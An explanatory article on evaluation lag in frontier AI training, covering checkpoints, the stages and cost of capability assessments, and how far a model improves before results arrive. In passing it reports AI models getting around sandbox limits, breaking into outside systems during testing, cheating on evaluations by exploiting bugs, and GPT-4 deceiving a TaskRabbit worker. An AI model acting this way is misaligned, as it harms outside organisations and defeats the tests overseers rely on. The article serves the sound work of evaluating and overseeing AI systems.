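# Evaluation lag during frontier AI training and the cost of pausing to wait for results

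## Training runs, checkpoints and the tests made on them

Evaluation lag is the time between saving a copy of an AI model for testing and getting a result that can settle a decision about it. Thorough tests for dangerous abilities take days or weeks, and the model usually keeps training in the meantime, so the results apply to an older version. The developer can accept this and keep training, or can pause the run until the results are in and pay for a chip cluster that sits idle or does less valuable work.

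### How a frontier run proceeds

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training changes in small steps. A frontier run is a developer's attempt to train one of the most capable models of its time. It has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as repairing a program or answering a hard question using web search. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

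The leading companies say little about their training schedules. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of how one model was trained, and anyone can download that model's weights. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks, using 6,144 chips. A shorter intermediate stage then taught it to handle much longer documents. Finally, it went through four weeks of RL on about 10,500 chips, making more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Beam is not among the most capable models of 2026, whose training runs may be longer or larger, but the order of its stages is typical.

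Beam's abilities kept improving as Reflection AI added RL compute, with no sign of a plateau, so the model was better at the end of those four weeks than in the middle. Reflection AI also trained separate versions for agentic work and for safety and merged them afterwards, so no checkpoint from the RL run was the model it released.

### What a checkpoint is

During training, the weights are held in the chips' memory, and a power failure would erase them. Developers therefore save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. If something goes wrong, engineers can also discard the recent work and restart from an earlier checkpoint, which is called a rollback.

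A training run can continue while a checkpoint is being written to permanent storage. *BitSnap* (2025) describes the basic scheme. The training software first copies the weights into the computers' ordinary memory, which is fast. Training then resumes while a background process moves the copy to permanent storage. Reflection AI's system also overlaps the copying with training. It starts the copy between two training steps and begins the next step's calculations immediately. Only the weight update has to wait until the copy is complete, because otherwise the checkpoint could mix old and new weights.

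Reflection AI calls the slowdown from saving checkpoints negligible. It saved a full pretraining checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. By its figures, pretraining took roughly 473,000 steps, and it saved a checkpoint about every twenty minutes. In the RL stage it saved one every two steps. However, *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that even advanced checkpointing methods can slow training, because copying data from chip to memory delays the next step. This delay is still small compared with an assessment that takes weeks. Developers have plenty of checkpoints to choose from for testing, and testers can run a copy on other machines while the original continues training.

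### The tests

The training loss, the error in the model's predictions, takes the least extra computation to measure because the training software calculates it anyway. Automated tests take more. In these, the model answers a fixed set of questions or completes a fixed set of tasks, and a program marks the results. They are quick enough to repeat on successive checkpoints. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints from five stages of one pretraining run on the same collection of software repairs, though the model was small by frontier standards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores can shift with the prompt format or the software settings, so a checkpoint can seem to have improved when only the test conditions have changed.

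Agentic tasks take longer. The model works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and testers check whether it reaches a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. One attempt can run for hours. Testers need many attempts, and they must repeat those that failed because the test environment broke. Expert-graded assessments are slower still, because specialists have to read and judge the model's output or work alongside it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that automation reduces the time and cost of many tests, but that some abilities will show up only with human raters or conversation partners.

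A capability assessment, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, usually mixes these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a cybersecurity example in which the company's Astra model scored 100% on an automated benchmark of writing working exploits for known flaws. A perfect score gives little information about how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also feared that the model had seen some of the answers in training. So the company built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts separately set the model to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

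OpenAI was trying to find out whether Astra had reached a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the company's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and its rules then required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Other companies have made similar commitments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each sets conditions for halting development when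 safeguards fall short.

A threshold concerns what a model *can* do, which a newly trained checkpoint may not show by default. Testers therefore spend much of their time on elicitation, trying different prompts, supplying tools and sometimes training the model further to bring out its best performance. Skipping this leads to scores that are too low. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step markedly improved its performance.

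Elicitation is also why a developer cannot simply order a faster assessment. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside testers who get three weeks or less usually lack time to build tools suited to the model or re-run failed tests, and often find only the obvious problems. A short assessment that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety.

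### The lag, day by day

In a hypothetical training run, engineers save a checkpoint on day 30 and give a copy to testers while training continues. The assessment takes three weeks, which is a realistic length.

| Day | Testers | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Receive a copy of the checkpoint | Continues from the same weights |
| 31 | Have the first automated scores | 1 day ahead of the copy |
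| 32–44 | Work on elicitation and run agentic tasks | 2 to 14 days ahead |
| 45–50 | Wait for experts to grade the results | 15 to 20 days ahead |
| 51 | Deliver a result the developer can act on | 21 days ahead |

The evaluation lag, L, is 51 − 30 = 21 days, which is three-quarters of the RL stage on a schedule like Beam's. L depends on the developer's decision as well as on the tests. The automated scores from day 31 do not end the lag if the decision depends on the expert-graded work, but they could if they were so low that nobody would expect the slower tests to change the decision.

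On day 51 the developer must decide about the current model, but all the evidence concerns the day-30 checkpoint. If that checkpoint was above the threshold, the current model almost certainly is too, and the developer may have spent three weeks training a model that already needed stronger safeguards. If it was below the threshold, nobody can apply that result to the current model without judging how much ability the 21 days of training since then could have added.

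One way to handle the gap is to test in parallel, also known as asynchronous assessment. Training continues during the tests, and the developer allows for the progress the model will make before the results arrive. Developers usually do this by setting an alert level, a test score below the capability threshold. If the day-30 checkpoint reaches the alert level, the developer acts as though the current model might have reached the threshold. This keeps the cluster in use and doesn't delay the finished model, but the developer has to rely on an estimate of how fast the model is improving, and a bad result may force a rollback that discards up to three weeks of work.

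The developer can instead halt the run. If engineers stop it on day 30 and the testers take three weeks, the result on day 51 still applies to the current model, and training resumes from the same checkpoint. The developer can also stop only some runs, training environments or uses of the model. A halt costs money because the developer pays as much for the chips as before and the finished model arrives later. Shevlane and colleagues thought that developers should get used to the prospect of halting. They recommended systems that use the idle computing time for other projects, and advised against firm promises to customers or investors about a particular model's release date.

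### Where the idea came from

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), by Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, proposed that a developer study weaker models before a large run to try to forecast what the run will produce. The developer should then test for extreme risks at regular intervals during training. A sufficiently worrying result should delay a run that has not begun or pause one that has. The developer would next find out why the ability or behaviour had appeared, and change the data, the training tasks or the model's design. If it still doubted that a safe model was possible at the planned size, it could train a smaller one. The paper discussed how long testing takes only in connection with release, for which it suggested a minimum duration. It did not address what happens when a run continues while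 its regular tests are under way.

A few months later, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) argued for testing more often. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk. Hillebrandt complained that developers who tested during training did so early on, or at steady or even lengthening intervals. He wanted the intervals to shrink as a run used more computing power, and the run to stop automatically if a test showed a sudden jump in capability. He also noted that tracking loss alone was not enough, because loss improves early while the abilities people care about can emerge late.

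The post is short and reports no experiments, and its automatic stop can only work with tests that a machine can score. More frequent testing also helps less when each test is slow. Suppose a developer sends a checkpoint to the testers every 10 days and each assessment takes 21. If an ability emerges just after one checkpoint, the developer may not learn of it for up to 31 days, with 10 spent waiting for the next checkpoint and 21 for the result. Halving the interval reduces this to 26 days, but no interval can bring it below 21. Hillebrandt's proposal is most useful for quick automated checks, which a developer can use to decide when to begin a slower assessment.

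### Why the question grew sharper in 2026

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during testing as the last of four hazards. Their example was a test in which evaluators used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. At the time, it was natural to think of release as the dangerous moment, since that is when outsiders get access to the model.

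By 2026 models routinely acted through tools, both in training and in use. Beam's RL stage ran up to 110,000 attempts at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can run code. Reflection AI restricted the sandboxes' network access because an agent with free access could harm outside systems or find ways to cheat at its tasks. A model with dangerous abilities can therefore do damage during training, and so can the copy that testers are running.

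At several companies, models have acted on outside systems during testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then in limited internal use, that got around the limits of its sandbox during an evaluation and took an action on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta in which models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. Google's cases dated from May but became public only in September. Pausing training would not have prevented such intrusions, because testers keep running the model after training stops.

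OpenAI paused some of its RL training in the summer of 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the growing risk of developing and testing models internally as one reason. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay at Anthropic in November. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During the research stage, including while an assessment is still running, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it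 cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended.

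## Working out how long an assessment takes

An assessment has six stages between the saved checkpoint and a usable result. Engineers first serve the checkpoint, which means loading it onto machines that testers can send requests to. Testers then work on elicitation, run the tasks, get experts to grade the output, and check the transcripts (the records of everything the model did) for cheating and faults. Finally, someone with authority signs off on the conclusion. Most stages need the output of the one before, so the evaluation lag is roughly the total time the stages take.

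The figures below are illustrative and describe an assessment of one dangerous ability, such as hacking. A slot is the capacity to run one attempt at a time, which requires a share of the chips that serve the model and a sandbox for the model to work in.

| Stage | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the checkpoint | Setting up and checking the test copy | 1 |
| Elicitation | Trying out prompts and tools | 3 |
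| Task runs | 1,000 runs of 16 hours on 250 slots | 2.7 |
| Expert grading | 300 transcripts at 1.5 hours each, 10 experts working 6 hours a day | 7.5 |
| Checks and sign-off | Looking for cheating and faults, then deciding | 3 |
| Total | | 17.2 |

### Serving the checkpoint

Most of the first day goes on setting up the software that runs the model, checking that the test copy behaves like the one in training, and producing the versions that testers need. Loading the weights takes little time. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide abilities that an attacker could bring back with a clever prompt or a little extra training. Developers therefore keep versions with fewer safety restrictions just for testing, and may train them further in the ability under test, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Adding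 chips does little to speed up this stage, but engineers can shorten it by building the serving software before the checkpoint exists, since the lag only starts when they save the checkpoint.

Mistakes at this stage cause long delays because they are found later. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run the tests again. In the 17-day example, a fault of this kind found after grading would mean repeating the task runs and the grading, which together take 10.2 days.

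### Elicitation

Testers try a prompt or a tool, look at what the model does and decide what to try next. Extra staff can follow several ideas at once, and extra slots let more trials run in parallel, but testers still need the results of one round before they can plan the next. With 16-hour tasks, three days is enough for at most four full-length rounds.

How long this stage takes depends mainly on how unfamiliar the model is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that for a small improvement on an earlier model, testers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using what they learned last time. A large jump in ability calls for more experiments.

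METR's work on Codex-Max shows how much a result can depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. With METR's own scaffold, the horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. With the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it was below one hour. METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a tester with time for only one scaffold could have been wrong by a factor of more than two. METR already had a good scaffold from its work on earlier models, so it didn't need to develop one during the assessment.

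### Running the tasks

This stage takes the number of runs times the hours per run, divided by the number of slots. Here that is 1,000 × 16 ÷ 250 = 64 hours, or 2.7 days, in four batches. With 1,000 slots, all the runs could go at once and finish in 16 hours, saving two days. Any more slots would sit empty, because one run can't be split across several slots. Each step the model takes depends on the result of the step before.

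The developer decides how many slots testers get, and outside testers often get few. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside testers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that a usage cap stops them from running large evaluations in the time they have. If the cap allowed only 50 runs at once, the task runs in the example would take 13.3 days and the whole assessment 28 days.

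The number of runs depends on how many times testers repeat each task. The 1,000 runs might be 125 tasks attempted eight times each. Repetition matters because an agent's results vary between attempts. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when researchers measured consistent success over eight. Testers can manage with fewer repeats if they have deep enough access to see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that these probabilities give a less noisy measurement than the model's final answers alone.

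### Expert grading

Grading 300 transcripts at an hour and a half each takes 450 hours. Ten experts working six hours a day would finish in 7.5 days, and twenty would finish in 3.75. More slots would not speed up the grading. Hiring is slow, and few people can judge whether an attack on a hardened browser is new or whether a laboratory protocol would work, so the developer needs to have these experts under contract before the checkpoint arrives.

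Testers also choose how many transcripts to grade. If the experts read all 1,000 instead of a sample of 300, they would need 25 days. Grading also ends two days sooner if the experts start when the first 250 runs finish, after 16 hours. This saves as much time as quadrupling the slots and needs no extra chips, but the experts may waste time on runs that later turn out to be faulty.

Some benchmarks use another model to do the grading. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, costs about $1,320 to grade with a small OpenAI model as judge, according to Hugging Face. Model grading works when the designers can break success down into a long list of specific criteria, as PaperBench's did. It is less reliable when grading requires judgement. METR published an updated set of tests in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue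 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Another task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. As testers include more open-ended tasks like these, extra machines can speed up a smaller share of the assessment.

### Checking the transcripts and signing off

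A model can get a high score without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR used GPT-5 to screen 385 Codex-Max runs for cheating. Staff read the 27 runs it flagged and judged that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The same screen had caught 95% of the runs in which METR already knew that a model had cheated.

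Machine screening makes this stage manageable. At METR's rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 70 flagged transcripts. If each takes an hour and a half to read, the ten experts in the example need just under two days, which leaves a day for sign-off.

Testers also have to look for runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the model. METR removed seven broken or unclear tasks from its Codex-Max results, and the estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Hugging Face reports that test-environment errors affected about 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. In the example, repeating 400 runs would take two more batches, or 1.3 days, before testers could grade the replacements.

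More checking does not always produce a clear number. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer in this position can either accept indirect evidence or wait for better tests, which could take much longer than the three days in the example.

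How long sign-off takes depends on how quickly the right people can meet and agree. Most developers keep the team that runs the tests separate from the one that trains the model, and some add reviewers who challenge the methods, which may improve the decision but rarely speeds it up. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers save time at the end by having testers write down their methods and scoring criteria before they begin, so reviewers can object early. It adds that testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it, and a fixed plan can then make those flaws harder to fix.

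Publication adds a step for outside testers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve both of METR's reports before METR could publish them, though METR understood this as a check for confidential information. A developer can act on the result without waiting for that approval. Errors can also remain after sign-off. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and on 22 September it corrected its scores on a health benchmark because of an error in the test setup.

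### Where extra money helps

With four times the slots, the example assessment takes 15.2 days instead of 17.2. With twice the experts it takes 13.4 days, and with both it takes 11.4. Even with unlimited slots and experts, it would take nearly 8 days: one to serve the checkpoint, three for elicitation, 16 hours for the longest runs, and three for checks and sign-off. To shorten it further, the developer has to prepare more before saving the checkpoint, do less elicitation or checking, or overlap the stages.

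Weekends also add to the lag, because training continues through them and most experts don't work. Suppose engineers serve the checkpoint on a Monday and testers work on elicitation from Tuesday to Thursday. The task runs start on Friday and finish on Sunday, and the experts begin grading the following Monday. The result arrives around midday on the Monday three weeks after the start, a lag of 21.5 days, which is close to the three weeks in the earlier example. On this calendar, extra slots save nothing, because the runs would finish on Friday night and grading still wouldn't start until Monday. Doubling the experts saves nearly six days, because the remaining work runs into one fewer weekend.

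### Longer tasks and a growing compute bill

Testers need harder tasks as models improve, and harder tasks usually take longer. If each run in the example took 32 hours instead of 16, the full set would take 5.3 days on the same 250 slots. Longer runs also leave graders more to read. If grading time doubled too, grading would take 15 days and the whole assessment 27. A run that crashes near the end would also take twice as long to repeat.

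Some tasks have a fixed length that faster chips can't reduce. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent gets 24 hours to train a machine-learning model for each of 75 competitions, so one pass takes 1,800 chip-hours. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, allows up to eight hours for each.

New tasks also need a human comparison, and timing a skilled person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks. Testers can do this in advance if they foresee the need. In November 2025 METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours and was building more. It tried Codex-Max on two of them, which staff had to score by hand, and the model failed every attempt. By June 2026, the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate that counted cheating as success was far beyond the range in which METR trusted its tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty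 and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and concluded that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". When a model is too capable for the existing tests to measure, the time spent building new ones is part of the lag.

Long runs use a lot of computing. According to Hugging Face, one public project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but running everything eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000. Runs in a dangerous-capability assessment can be far more expensive. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, although the model gained little beyond 5 million. At $15 per million tokens, the price Hugging Face quotes for input to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost $480 before any discount for re-read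 text, and a thousand such attempts would cost $480,000.

This is a small sum for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. The number of chips it can free at once limits how fast it can finish an assessment. Completing 1,000 runs takes the same total computing whether they take 64 hours on 250 slots or 16 hours on 1,000, but the faster option needs four times as many chips at once, and they have to come from training, research or customers. Outside testers with fixed budgets have to run fewer tasks or fewer repeats, so the main effect of a higher bill is less accurate results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

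Running fewer tasks helps less than it used to. Researchers cut the computing for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best known reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. In the example, a reduction at either end of that range would cut the task runs from four batches to two and save 1.3 days. A smaller test may rank models correctly but still be too coarse to show whether one of them has crossed a threshold.

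Computing isn't always the largest expense. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built from serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said his company would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

### How long real assessments have taken

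The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. For a model close to a threshold, testing for specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive it, and longer if the first findings need investigation. The 17-day example is slightly above that range.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers often get much less. According to *Expanding External Access*, those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Two of them, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. METR sent OpenAI its draft report on Codex-Max ten days after first getting access, and those ten days included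 the change of checkpoint and the bug.

Some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed this to the arrangement being voluntary, which leaves testers dependent on a company's goodwill for access. These figures reflect how much time companies allow, which may be much less than a thorough assessment needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the AI Security Institute was unable to check the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

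Broader questions take months. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles to further progress changed several times. METR's report came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Because METR was studying a company's rate of progress over time, the 78 days are not an evaluation lag for any one checkpoint.

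Experiments with human volunteers are even slower. A randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The models were several months old by then, though the organisers may have known the outcome well before publication. More chips would not have shortened the trial, because people do laboratory work at their own pace. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run studies like this for every model. It suggests running them occasionally to estimate the general level of risk, then applying the findings to similar models.

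### GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented case from 2026 is OpenAI's Astra, whose cybersecurity tests were discussed earlier. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after internal evaluations "over the past few days" and assessments by experts. Government agencies and outside safety organisations were still to test the model. On 18 August OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it announced the model's release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

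OpenAI said that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations between the two announcements. It did not date each test, but at least one, a benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, must have been finished after the start of August because the flaws dated from June to August 2026. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

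The experts' work on the hardened browser and operating system was more direct evidence for the threshold. Astra's browser attack took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The August announcement had already drawn on some expert judgement, so this work may have been partly complete by then.

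The 25 days between the announcements don't measure the evaluation lag. OpenAI has not said when it saved the checkpoint that it tested in early August, so the lag may have started well before 7 August. The company may also have reached its conclusion some days before 1 September, or tested a newer checkpoint later in the month. If "preliminary" was accurate on 18 August, confirmation came between 11 and 25 days after the first announcement.

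The lag also depended on how much certainty the decision required. After days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, so it tightened security and paused some internal work. Confirming that Astra had reached the threshold took weeks. A developer that acts as soon as it can't rule out a threshold therefore has a much shorter lag than one that waits for confirmation, but it will sometimes act on a false alarm.

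## Working out how far training moves on in the meantime

To use a late result, a developer has to estimate how much the model changed during the lag. The quickest way is to count the computing that training used in that time. A better way is to measure how fast test scores are rising, but this requires scores from several checkpoints of the same run.

### Counting progress as compute

Suppose a run lasts 90 days and uses the same amount of compute every day. If the evaluation lag is 21 days, the result for a checkpoint saved on day 30 arrives on day 51. By then the current model has had 51 ÷ 30 = 1.7 times as much compute as the checkpoint. In general the ratio is (t + L) ÷ t, where t is the day of the checkpoint and L is the lag in days.

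| Checkpoint saved | Result arrives | Compute ratio | Doublings of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 31 | 3.1 | 1.63 |
| Day 30 | Day 51 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| Day 60 | Day 81 | 1.35 | 0.43 |
| Day 69 | Day 90 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

The same 21-day lag matters less as the run goes on, because it adds proportionally less to the training already done. Results for any checkpoint saved after day 69 arrive after the run ends.

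In pretraining, this ratio is a rough guide to how much the model has improved, because training loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and each doubling of compute lowers it by a broadly similar proportion. The developer can therefore estimate the improvement from an earlier period in the same run with the same ratio. Compute also grew about 1.7 times between day 18 and day 30, so the improvement over those 12 days suggests what to expect between day 30 and day 51. The estimate is rough because, as Hillebrandt noted, some abilities emerge only after most of the fall in loss.

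Counting days only works if a run uses compute at a constant rate, and few runs do. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage of training a small model at the Italian company Engineering Group. Pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours in 23 days. After a short stage on long documents, the team spent a week on mid-training, which was meant to improve the model's reasoning and used only 12,000 chip-hours. By the end of that week, a checkpoint saved just before it had a compute ratio of 1.05, whereas counting days would have given about 1.29. The chips also ran less efficiently in mid-training, so the ratio is 1.02 when measured by the calculations they performed.

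### Why the ratio fails in reinforcement learning

The model can change a lot even when the ratio is small. Suppose pretraining fills the first 60 days of the 90-day run and RL fills the last 30. A checkpoint saved on day 65 has had five days of RL. When its result arrives on day 86, the current model has had 26 days of RL, more than five times as much, although the ratio for the whole run is only 1.32.

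Scores can also rise steeply with little compute, especially at the start of RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that one model trained with RL straight after pretraining more than tripled its performance within 80 training iterations. *DAPO* (2025) reports a model's accuracy rising from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, difficult problems from an American school mathematics competition. This took half as many training steps as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used to reach 47% with a model of the same size. With a standard version of the RL method, the DAPO team's model reached only 30%. The gain therefore depends on the training method as well as the compute, and a developer may change the method in the middle of a run. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same problems, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

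Some of these early gains may be abilities that better elicitation would have found in the older checkpoint, since the models had little practice in working through a problem at length before RL. However, *SimpleRL-Zoo* also compared a model before and after RL, and the trained version stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead even when both versions had up to 128 tries at each question.

One published case happens to match the 21-day lag. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models and training methods, resumed RL on its Olmo 3 32B Think model for 21 days on 224 chips. The model gained more than 5 points on AIME, more than 4 on a logic puzzle test and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests instruction following. According to an online summary, *Olmo 3*, which is a weaker source than Ai2's own pages, the model's original training took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. If that is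 right and the chips were similar, the extra three weeks added only 8% to the total compute, so a developer judging by compute alone would have expected almost no change.

### Measuring the growth rate

A developer can leave compute out and measure the change in test scores directly. The growth rate, g, is the number of points by which a score rises per day:

g = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (days between the two checkpoints)

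The expected progress during the lag is g × L, where g is the rate of improvement and L is the length of the lag. Suppose a model scores 22 on an automated hacking test on day 10, 31 on day 20 and 40 on day 30. Then g = (40 − 22) ÷ 20 = 0.9 points per day. Over a 21-day lag the model should gain about 19 points, reaching about 59 on day 51. A developer that tests in parallel can use this figure to set its alert level.

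A developer will usually estimate g from quick automated tests and assume that the slower, expert-graded results would have risen at the same rate, which may not be true. The scores also vary by chance. If each score comes from 100 independent attempts, the 95% range for the day-51 forecast runs from about 37 to 80. With 1,000 attempts per checkpoint, it narrows to between 52 and 66. Both ranges assume that the score keeps rising in a straight line.

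How testers run the test can also bias g. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its sets of hacking tests, to keep results comparable over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what models can do and that recent models benefit most from larger allowances, so g may come out too low. The same could happen within a run, since one model's answers in *SimpleRL-Zoo* grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 during RL. For another model in that paper, the gap between succeeding on a single try and succeeding at least once in eight tries widened as training continued. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a growth rate based on single tries may understate how fast the danger is growing.

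An average score can hide gains and losses that offset each other. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* cites work showing that overall accuracy can rise while a model starts to fail questions it previously answered correctly. A model that learns ten new tasks and forgets eight shows a net gain of two, although its performance has changed on eighteen. Testers can catch this by comparing checkpoints task by task.

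A test that is too easy makes g look like zero. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small number of partners in April 2026, solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt, even with the token limit. A later checkpoint could not have scored higher on those tasks, however much it had improved.

Borrowing g from an earlier run is risky, even when the same organisation trained both models. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* and *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* give AIME 2024 scores for two models of the same size at three points in their later training. Each model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through RL.

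| Model | After example answers | After answer pairs | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

RL added 32.6 points to the first model and 0.8 to the second, which was already much better at this test. Ai2 then trained the second model for 21 more days. Its AIME 2024 score after that was 80.6, according to the online summary, a gain of 3.8 points. Even within one run, the gain from early RL would have been a poor forecast of the later gain.

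More training does not always raise the score a developer cares about. The research group AIML-TUDA continued RL on a smaller Olmo model for about 1,850 steps. According to the group's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, the model became safer and better at following instructions, but its reasoning stayed about the same.

### When the score jumps

A straight line through past scores can't predict a sudden jump. In the example above, suppose the model learns on day 40 to notice and fix its own mistakes during long tasks, and the score reaches 80 by day 51. The forecast of 59 would be 21 points too low, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the scores up to day 30.

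On tasks with many steps, steady improvement at each step can produce a sharp rise in full successes. If an attack requires 32 steps in a row and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from a failure. Because of this pattern, the average number of steps completed usually gives a better estimate of g than the number of full successes.

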